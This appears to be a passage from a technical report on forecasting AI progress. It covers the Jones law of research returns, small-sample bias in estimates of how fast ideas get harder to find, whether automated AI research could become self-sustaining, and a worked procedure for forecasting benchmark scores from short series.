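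The choice of measure matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they compared the quality of final results and ignored the computation used. That measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Both findings can be true because improvement within a run slows down. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that does 5% better at every point passes the expert's final score after about 20 hours. Its final score is only 1.05 times the expert's, but its compute multiplier is about 2. So as models catch up with experts, small, steady improvements in quality can produce rapidly growing compute savings. The slower trend, in quality, is the one to extend when forecasting how good AI-designed experiments will be. The faster trend, in compute savings, is relevant to how much AI could speed up research, if the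 savings on eight tasks with quick and clear feedback carry over to a developer's own work.

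## Estimates of how strongly AI progress feeds on itself

AI systems that save computation could make AI research cheaper, which could lead to more research and further savings. But discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. AI forecasters have compared these two effects using a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The Jones law of motion

Let $A$ be efficiency, for example the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed test score. Let $I$ be research input, such as the number of researchers. The law describes the growth rate of $A$:

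$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research helps, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 0.5 and efficiency doubles while research input stays the same, growth of 40% a year slows to 28%. Research input would have to double to restore the 40% rate.

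The returns to research effort are $r = \lambda/\beta$. If research input grows at a steady rate $g_I$, efficiency growth settles at the rate $g_A$ where $\lambda g_I = \beta g_A$, so $g_A = r g_I$. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe $r$ as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so $I$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises over time if $r$ is above 1 and falls if $r$ is below 1. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a first doubling that takes one month:

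| r | Days for each successive doubling of software |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even at $r = 0.7$, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress becomes slow. These figures assume no duplicated work ($\lambda = 1$). A lower $\lambda$ would bring the top and bottom rows closer to the middle one.

### How a short series distorts the exponents

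Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, turn the law into a regression by taking logarithms:

$$\log(\text{growth rate of } A) \approx \log\theta - \beta \log A_{\text{start}} + \lambda \log \bar I + \varepsilon$$

Here $A_{\text{start}}$ is efficiency at the start of each period and $\bar I$ is average research input during that period. An unexpectedly good period raises efficiency at the start of every later one, so $\log A_{\text{start}}$ is predetermined but not strictly exogenous, like the previous score in an autoregression.

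Erdil and colleagues do not discuss the small-sample bias that should result. Its size, given below, is inferred from their equation and the formulas for a single series, and assumes small surprises around steady growth.

If research input grows at a steady rate, $\log \bar I$ is a straight line in time, and the regression in effect includes a constant and a trend. Let $g$ be the average growth of $\log A$ per period. Departures of $\log A$ from its steady path then have a persistence of $\rho = 1-\beta g$. A surprise of size $\varepsilon$ in log growth raises $\log A$ by about $g\varepsilon$, so the factor $\varphi$ in Stambaugh's formula is $1/g$. With $T$ periods, this gives

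$$E[\hat\beta]-\beta \approx \frac{2+4\rho}{T g}$$

The regression therefore overstates $\beta$, which makes ideas appear to get harder to find more quickly than they do. The denominator $Tg$ is the total growth of $\log A$ over the sample, so recording the same history monthly instead of yearly doesn't reduce the bias. To reduce it, the forecaster needs a history in which efficiency has grown more.

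Suppose efficiency and research input both triple every year for ten years, and both exponents are 0.5. Then $g$ is 1.10, $\rho$ is 0.45 and the bias is 0.35, so the average estimate of $\beta$ is about 0.85.

The estimate of $\lambda$ rises too. If OLS exaggerates how much past progress slows growth, it must also exaggerate how much research speeds it up, or the fitted growth rate would fall too steeply over the sample. If $\kappa$ is the slope of $\log A$ on $\log \bar I$,

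$$E[\hat\lambda]-\lambda \approx \kappa\,(E[\hat\beta]-\beta)$$

In the example, $\kappa$ is 1, so the average estimate of $\lambda$ is also 0.85 and the ratio of the two averages is still 1. On a steady growth path, $\kappa$ equals $r$, and the two errors cancel in the ratio.

Away from that path, the bias pulls the ratio towards $\kappa$. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, but efficiency has recently grown 2.4 times as fast as research input, so $\kappa$ is about 2.4. If the regression again overstates $\beta$ by 0.35, the ratio of the average estimates is 1.46. A forecaster who relied on this ratio would expect automated research to accelerate when it would actually slow down.

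The argument for $\lambda$ also requires research input to be strictly exogenous. If a surprising success attracts money and staff, research input is only predetermined too, and the estimate of $\lambda$ has a separate bias that could push it down.

Even if the estimate of $r$ is right, overestimating the exponents makes an acceleration look too abrupt. With full automation and an $r$ of 1.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last if $\beta$ is 0.5, but 26% less if $\beta$ is 0.85.

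### Estimates for the US economy and for chess

The simplest estimate of $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Erdil and colleagues apply it to US data for 1948 to 2014 that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compiled. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an $r$ of 0.27.

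Estimating the exponents separately is much harder, because the logarithms of productivity and research input have a correlation of 0.974. Only about 5% of the variation in one is independent of the other ($1-0.974^2$), so the 67 yearly observations amount to an effective sample of about 3. This correlation affects the estimate of the ratio $r$ much less. If both series grew at perfectly constant rates, we could still estimate $r$ from the data, but not either exponent.

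The regression is no use for these data, since productivity sometimes fell and the logarithm of negative growth does not exist. Erdil and colleagues instead use maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed series most probable. They apply it to a version of the law with random shocks:

| | β | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 5.42 (2.51) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.245 |
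| Stockfish chess engine | 0.476 (0.066) | 0.392 (0.079) | 0.825 (0.15) |

The brackets contain standard errors from 100 bootstrap refits. The standard error for the US ratio is 17.4, but Erdil and colleagues explain that it should be infinite because $r$ divides one noisy estimate by another. In six refits, $\lambda$ was negative, implying that more research slowed progress. Without those six, the median $r$ is 0.251 and its standard error is 0.056.

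A test of the hypothesis that research input has no effect ($\lambda = 0$) gives a p-value of 0.13. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research influences productivity. A forecaster can still accept the estimate of $r$, but only by assuming that this influence exists.

Small-sample bias makes the US value of $\beta$ even less informative. Maximum likelihood also predicts each value from the one before, so a similar bias probably applies. Productivity grew by only 0.93 in logarithms over the whole period, and the formula gives a bias of about 6 even if the true $\beta$ is zero, which is more than the estimate of 5.42. The actual bias is probably smaller, because research input did not grow at a perfectly steady rate, but I would not treat 5.42 as evidence that ideas became harder to find.

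The chess data are better. They come from Stockfish, an open-source engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues convert 255 measurements of its playing strength into efficiency and use the number of tests completed per day as research input. The two series are much less alike than in the US data, so the standard errors of both exponents are small. This should also limit the bias in $\beta$, because the fit no longer attributes most of the rise in efficiency to the rise in research input. Research input has a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004).

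The growth-rate ratio is a poor estimate of $r$ for Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, which is almost three times the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.825. With an $r$ of 0.825, the law implies long-run growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish was still improving much faster than it could sustain. The 95% interval for $r$ runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, so even with hundreds of observations, it is unclear whether $r$ is above 1.

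### Estimates from a single change in efficiency

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. A single average cannot determine the law's parameters, so they combined it with priors. Under these priors alone, $r$ had a 90% probability of being between 0.027 and 37.5. They measured research input by the number of authors publishing on each subject.

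| Software | Median r | 90% interval | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The intervals are far narrower than the prior, but not because the data show how progress responds to research. For both AI subjects, the median is close to the growth-rate ratio, partly because Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which efficiency and research input would typically grow together at that ratio. If the true situation resembles chess, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of three.

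Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and it is based on the weakest measurement. The source for SAT solver progress reports that software has contributed at least as much as hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that software efficiency doubled every two years, as hardware efficiency did under Moore's law.

### Errors that more data would not remove

Small-sample bias would disappear if efficiency kept growing under the same law for long enough. Several other errors would remain.

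One arises because developers choose how much data and computing power to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines this problem in a 2024 study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That study compares models' losses (their prediction errors) and attributes to better algorithms the improvement over time that larger models and datasets do not explain. In Whitfill's simplified version,

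$$\log L = k - b\,(\log D + u) - m\,t$$

where $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the amount of training data, $t$ is the date and $u$ is the part of a developer's algorithmic quality that the data do not record. The rate of algorithmic progress is $m/b$.

If developers with good algorithms also tend to have large datasets, perhaps because both depend on skilled engineers, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data. Its estimate of $b$ is then too high and its estimate of $m$ too low, so it understates algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if a developer with better algorithms can lead the market without using as much data.

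Whitfill proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the covariance between $\log D$ and $u$, provided that datasets grow over time, data and algorithms both help, and any negative covariance is not too strong. The theorem describes the value that the estimate approaches in a very large sample, so adding more models would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

Whitfill then simulated losses for the dataset sizes and dates in the 2024 study, using a true rate of progress of 45% a year and running 1,000 simulations for each correlation between data and hidden quality. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5. These estimates depend on how much hidden quality varies, which nobody has measured.

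There is some evidence for a negative correlation. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a $b$ of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimates 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means the study overstates progress by a factor of about nine. Correcting for this would reduce a yearly tripling of efficiency to yearly growth of about 13%, and would reduce a growth-rate estimate of $r$ to about a ninth of its value. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the study attributes the difference to the scale of its models. Experiments that assign computing power or algorithms at random would avoid the problem.

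Growth in computing power also complicates estimates of $r$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case it describes, a better algorithm is useless until developers have enough computing power to exploit it. Efficiency and computing power have grown together for years, so the historical record may not show whether algorithms would keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips, which is what matters for $r$ after full automation.

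Research input is also hard to define. For chess, Erdil and colleagues could have counted only the people working on leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Narrow counts often grow faster in a new field because they start from a smaller base, and faster growth in research input lowers the estimate of $r$. Counting only researchers raises the estimate if the computing power for their experiments grew faster than their numbers, because progress that came from computers is then attributed to people.

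Errors in measuring efficiency usually inflate the estimate of $\beta$, even in long series, for the same reason that run noise in a middle model's score lowers the correlation between successive gains.

### Is AI progress already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could now accelerate its own progress without any growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

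$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

Here $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point, and $s$ is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 (one unit in natural logarithms).

They set $r$ to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $s$ at 6.5 from a regression of ECI scores on training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute. The condition then holds if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

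Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding tools had no clearly established benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that progress was not self-sustaining over this period.

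However, the effect of each point may have increased recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happens after full automation. Research effort would then rise in proportion to software efficiency, so $u \times s$ would equal 1 and only $r$ would matter. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else held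 research back. They acknowledge that this relies on limited data and a stylized model. They agree that current productivity gains are below the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

The two papers are compatible, because today's $u \times s$ is well below 1 (about 0.6 with 9% per point). But at the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, an $r$ of 1.9 would raise the product of all three quantities to about 1.1, just enough to make progress self-sustaining already.

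To see how much this matters, we can vary the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lower estimates cover only pre-training, while the tenfold one covers all of a model's development. The table keeps research effort tripling each year. In the third column, $s$ is fixed at 6.5. In the last column, we choose $s$ so that efficiency growth and a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute together explain the ECI frontier's rise of 14 points a year.

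| Yearly growth of efficiency | r | Threshold for u, with s = 6.5 | Threshold for u, with s matched to the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 37% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 21% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 19% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 13% |

In the third column, tenfold growth reverses the conclusion, because 9% per point exceeds the threshold of 7%. But tenfold growth and an $s$ of 6.5 would together imply that the ECI rises by about 25 points a year, far faster than it has risen. If $s$ is set to match the observed trend, every threshold is above 9%. These calculations are not in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, but they suggest that its conclusion about the past two years is more robust than its estimate of $r$.

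Small-sample bias has little direct effect on this result, because Cunningham and colleagues divide one growth rate by another rather than fitting the law to a short series. Their estimate depends on efficiency and research effort growing at steady rates, an assumption that failed for chess and may be failing in AI too. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If that made research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, efficiency has had little time to respond, and the current ratio of growth rates would understate $r$.

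## What the bias does to forecasts

Suppose gains have a true persistence of 0.8 and a forecaster has ten pairs of consecutive gains. Kendall's formula gives a bias of −0.34, so the persistence estimate averages about 0.46. If one model gains a point more than expected, the gain $h$ models later is expected to be $\rho^h$ points higher, where $\rho$ is the persistence. The half-life, $\ln 0.5/\ln\rho$, is the number of models it takes for half the surprise to fade. The total effect, $1/(1-\rho)$, is how many points higher the score ends up once all the extra gains are added.

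| After a surprise of one point | True persistence, 0.8 | Average estimate, 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gain at the next model | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Extra gain three models later | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Half-life in models | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Total effect on the score | 5.0 | 1.9 |

The forecaster mistakes a lasting acceleration for a temporary one. The second column applies to an estimate equal to the average, but individual estimates vary widely. Any estimate of 1 or more implies that the surprise never fades.

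When persistence is high, small errors in estimating it have large effects on the implied half-life. In *Bias Correction and Out-of-Sample Forecast Accuracy*, Kim and Durmaz (2010) estimated the persistence of a quarterly index of commodity prices at 0.950, which implies a half-life of 3.4 years. One correction raised the estimate to 0.969 and the half-life to 5.5 years, and another raised them to 0.975 and 6.8 years.

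### Why the next forecast suffers less

The bias affects point forecasts, the single best guesses, less than the table suggests. Ledolter (2009), in *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions*, simulated forecasts with the ordinary estimate and with Kendall's and Quenouille's corrections. The bias had little effect on point forecasts, but it made 95% prediction intervals too narrow for forecasts more than one step ahead.

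A likely reason is that the forecaster estimates the average gain from the same data. If the last gain was high and persistence is 0.8, the gains before it were probably high too, so the estimated average is too high. This partly offsets the low estimate of persistence. If the last of eleven gains is one point above the true average, a rough calculation puts the next three forecasts at 0.74, 0.62 and 0.57 points above that average, close to the correct values of 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. A forecaster who takes the average from a long-run trend and estimates only persistence from the short series loses this offset and forecasts 0.46, 0.21 and 0.10.

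The bias makes forecast intervals too narrow. For the third gain ahead, a persistence of 0.46 implies a forecast variance of 1.26 times the variance of one innovation, while the true persistence implies 2.05. Errors in the estimated coefficients increase the forecast error further. Magnus and Pesaran (1989), in *The Exact Multi-period Mean-square Forecast Error for the First-order Autoregressive Model*, calculated the average squared error exactly, and with ten observations it is 3.62 times the innovation variance. An interval based on 1.26 is therefore only about 60% as wide as it should be.

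### False plateaus

Regressing each score on the previous one can make progress appear to have a ceiling when it has none. If the estimated persistence $\hat\rho$ is below 1, the forecasts level off at $\hat c/(1-\hat\rho)$, where $\hat c$ is the estimated constant. Small-sample bias pushes $\hat\rho$ below 1, so a random walk with upward drift, which rises without limit, will often appear to level off.

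For six such scores with an average gain equal to the standard deviation of the gains, the bias is roughly −0.14, so a typical estimate is 0.86. If the scores have risen steadily, the fitted equation predicts that the next gain will be only 58% of the average gain. The predicted gains then keep shrinking, and the predicted scores level off about four average gains above the latest model's score. The six OpenAI scores gave an estimate of 0.93 and a ceiling of 178 ECI points. A series with no ceiling would typically give an even lower estimate, 0.86, so the fitted ceiling is not evidence of a limit.

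Adding a linear trend removes the permanent ceiling but makes the bias worse. With ten pairs and a true persistence near 1, the average estimate is only about 0.27, so the forecaster would expect a model's lead over the trend line to shrink by 73% at the next release. If the line rises by 1.7 points per model and the latest model is 2 points above it, the forecast gain is about 0.2 points, so the forecaster predicts almost no progress just after an unusually good model. For a random walk with drift, the best forecast is still a gain of 1.7 points.

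Magnus and Pesaran's results show how much this can worsen forecasts when scores rise. The last row of the next table gives their average squared errors for ten scores with a persistence of 0.99 and a starting gain of about one standard deviation of the innovations. The other rows apply to a random walk with the same drift, which behaves almost identically over so few scores. All errors are in units of the innovations' variance.

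| Forecast | One model ahead | Two ahead | Three ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last score plus the true average gain | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Last score plus the estimated average gain | 1.11 | 2.44 | 4.00 |
| Last score, no change | 2.00 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| Regression of score on previous score | 1.55 | 4.39 | 9.30 |

For forecasts three models ahead, the regression has more than twice the squared error of extending the average gain, and the gap widens with fewer scores. Magnus and Pesaran prove that the average squared error is finite only up to $(n-3)/2$ steps ahead, where $n$ is the number of scores. With six scores, that means one step. Beyond that limit, the rare series with extreme estimates produce errors so large that the average is infinite.

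Fitted S-curves have a related problem. Before its turning point, an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so data from that period contain little information about the height of the ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's time horizons, with separate curves for base models and for reasoning, and forecasts a plateau in the near future. This shape fitted much better than the two alternatives within the same model. But the model assumes that progress will level off without significant breakthroughs, and it places the turning point for reasoning after the end of the data.

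METR has since added more points to its chart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, notes that the chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, over three times its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so the plateau had not begun by then.

### Why a less biased coefficient can forecast worse

A forecast's accuracy depends on the total error in the coefficient, and correcting the bias can increase that error by adding variance. With ten pairs and a true persistence of 0.5, correcting the estimate by solving Kendall's formula raises the total error from about 0.37 to 0.39. After a gain 3 points above average, that error alone would move the next forecast by about 1.1 points without the correction and 1.2 points with it.

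An unbiased estimate of persistence can still produce biased forecasts, and the bias grows further ahead because the forecast uses powers of the estimate. Suppose the true persistence is 0.8 and two forecasters estimate it at 0.6 and 1.0, which average to the true value. Five models later, the first expects 8% of a surprise to remain and the second expects all of it. These average 54%, but the correct figure is 33%. On average, such forecasts are too high after good news and too low after bad news.

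Simulations suggest that correction helps mainly when persistence is very high. Kim and Durmaz tested two corrections on series of 50 to 500 observations, with 5,000 series per setting. Both clearly improved forecasts at a persistence of 0.975 or more, but at lower values the extra variance often cancelled the benefit. They also forecast seven commodity price indices from 1974 to 2008. The corrected forecasts were generally more accurate than OLS, except for the textile index, which had fairly low persistence.

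Medel and Pincheira (2015), in *The Out-of-sample Performance of an Exact Median-Unbiased Estimator*, report a more favourable result for Andrews's correction. They simulated 10,000 series per setting, with persistence from 0.90 to 0.99 and 50 to 200 observations for each estimate. The corrected forecasts beat OLS in about 95% of comparisons. But the search they describe considers only values up to 0.20 below the true persistence, which a forecaster would not know, so the 95% is probably too high. Even with this advantage, at 50 observations and a persistence of 0.9, the correction made no difference one step ahead and reduced the error by only 4% twelve steps ahead.

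Fitting a trend increases the bias, so removing the bias can improve forecasts more. *Forecasting autoregressive time series with bias-corrected parameter estimators* reports substantial forecast improvements for models with a linear trend and persistence close to 1, especially in small samples.

The evidence is more consistent for prediction intervals. Clements and Kim compared three corrections on highly persistent series in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series*, and all three gave better intervals than an uncorrected bootstrap. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregression using asymptotically mean-unbiased estimators* also finds a substantial improvement in small samples. Forecasts one step ahead may not need a correction. Helske and Nyblom (2015) found in *Improved frequentist prediction intervals for autoregressive models by simulation* that the interval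 formula from ordinary regression comes very close to its stated coverage for these forecasts, because it allows for uncertainty in the coefficients.

### When a simple forecast wins

A forecaster can assume a value for persistence instead of estimating it. Forecasting that the next gain will equal the last one assumes a persistence of 1, and forecasting the average gain assumes 0. The next table compares the errors of both forecasts with those of OLS when the forecaster has seen ten gains. The OLS errors come from Magnus and Pesaran, and the others follow from the standard variance formulas for a stationary series.

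| True ρ | Gains ahead | OLS | Repeat the last gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.28 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.42 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.62 | 2.71 | 3.02 |

In every row, one of the two simple forecasts beats OLS, but the forecaster doesn't know in advance which one. For forecasts one gain ahead, OLS is never much worse than the better of the two, so it works as a hedge for the next model. It is a poor hedge for the third model ahead if persistence is high.

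Medel and Pincheira found something similar in longer series. A forecast of no change beat the corrected autoregression by up to 22% when persistence was very high, and averaging the two forecasts gave robust results. Their explanation is that assuming no change, even when that is slightly wrong, can do less harm than using a badly estimated coefficient.

Simple methods that use recent data also did well in tests on AI scores. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares several methods of using earlier results to predict benchmark scores in the next month or year. Methods that account for when the evaluations took place, including one that just repeats the latest score, were more accurate than averaging all past scores.

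Data from other series can also help. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, left out the last record on each of 254 machine-learning benchmarks and predicted the improvement from the earlier records. A model that pooled the benchmarks had an error of 16.9%, against 24.0% for predicting no improvement. Predicting no improvement was bound to do badly, since every target was a new record.

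The speedrunning data give a fairer test. Fitting a separate model to the first three records in each category gave an error of 3.54%, almost the same as the 3.55% from predicting no improvement. Pooling the categories reduced the error to 3.29%. With 30 records per category, pooling no longer helped. A forecaster with six models from one developer is much closer to the three-record case.

### Forecasts over several models

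Instead of forecasting gains one at a time, a forecaster can regress the total gain over the next $J$ models on a current predictor. Boudoukh and colleagues derive the bias of this slope when the predictor has no true effect and the forecaster uses every possible starting point:

$$-\frac{\varphi}{T}\left[J(1+\rho)+\frac{2\rho(1-\rho^J)}{1-\rho}\right]$$

For $J = 1$ this is Stambaugh's formula, and $\rho$ and $\varphi$ have the same meanings as there.

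With twelve gains, a forecaster can form ten overlapping three-model totals, or four that don't overlap. Using overlapping totals makes the bias slightly worse. At a persistence of 0.8, the bias is −0.78φ with overlapping totals and −0.75φ with separate ones, compared with −0.28φ when predicting only the next gain. Overlapping totals reuse the same gains, so ten of them contain much less information than ten separate totals would. The bias formulas are only a rough guide for twelve gains, because the simulations that support them had at least 300 observations.

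Like a short AI series, one of those simulations had few separate data points. It used 300 observations and totals over 60 periods, which leaves only five totals that don't overlap. At a persistence of 0.95, overlap increased the bias by 29%. The regression also appeared to explain 29.6% of the variance on average, although the predictor had no effect.

Boudoukh and colleagues show that estimating the one-step equation and extending it to $J$ steps is less biased than using overlapping totals. The advantage shrinks as persistence approaches 1, and the method fails if the one-step equation is wrong.

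### A forecasting procedure

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Count the separate training runs behind the scores, not the model names, then the usable pairs, T.
2. Name the regression. State whether it relates scores to scores or gains to gains, and whether it includes a trend.
3. Calculate the expected bias at several plausible values of ρ. With fewer than ten pairs, check the formula by simulation.
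4. Correct the estimate, and reject the correction if it gives an implausible value or a larger total error in simulations.
5. Widen the interval to include uncertainty in the coefficients. For several steps ahead, simulate future scores from the corrected equation.
6. Compare the forecast with a no-change forecast and a constant-growth forecast, which adds the average gain, on models left out of the fit.

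*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives a good example of the last step. It splits the models into four equal groups by date, fits each method to the first group and predicts the second, then fits it to the first two and predicts the third, and so on. Only frontier models count towards the error. The best method it tests predicts a general capability score from the release date, then uses that score to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points.

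The following six scores are invented, and each model comes from a separate training run.

| Model | Invented score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | |
| B | 42 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 3 |
| D | 48 | 3 |
| E | 53 | 5 |
| F | 57 | 4 |

The six runs leave four usable pairs of gains. Regressing each gain on the previous one, with a constant and no trend, gives a slope of 0.26 with a standard error of 0.50.

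At a persistence of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, Kendall's formula gives biases of −0.25, −0.63 and −0.85, so the average estimates would be −0.25, −0.13 and −0.05. The formula probably exaggerates the bias at high persistence in a series this short, but these averages differ by much less than the standard error, so the slope can't be used to tell the three persistence values apart. Even if the gains were unrelated, a slope of 0.26 would be only about one standard error above its expected value of −0.25.

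Correcting the slope with Kendall's formula raises it to 2.05. The next three gains would then be 5.3, 7.9 and 13.4, taking the score from 57 to about 84. Three gains at the average of 3.4 would take it to about 67. The correction clearly fails the fourth step.

The uncorrected regression predicts 60.9 for the next model. An interval based only on the spread of the residuals, with the usual 1.96 multiplier, runs from 58.8 to 63.1. The ordinary regression formula, with the larger multiplier required for two degrees of freedom, gives an interval from 55.4 to 66.5.

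For the comparison on held-out models, the forecaster predicts E from the first four models and F from the first five:

| Forecast | Model E (actual score 53) | Model F (actual score 57) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 48 | 53 | 4.5 |
| Constant growth | 50.7 | 56.3 | 1.7 |
| Repeat the last gain | 51 | 58 | 1.6 |
| Gain on previous gain, OLS | 51 | 59 | 2.0 |

Two predictions are too few to rank the last three methods. But the estimated slope was 0 with the first four models, 1 with five and 0.26 with six, so the regression is too unstable to measure momentum. Constant growth is a sensible choice because it needs only one estimate. It predicts a score of 60.4 for the next model, with a 95% interval from about 57 to 64 if gains are independent. Repeating the last gain gives 61, so the difference between these two forecasts is much smaller than the uncertainty in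 either. Three models ahead, constant growth predicts 67, with an interval from 60 to 74.
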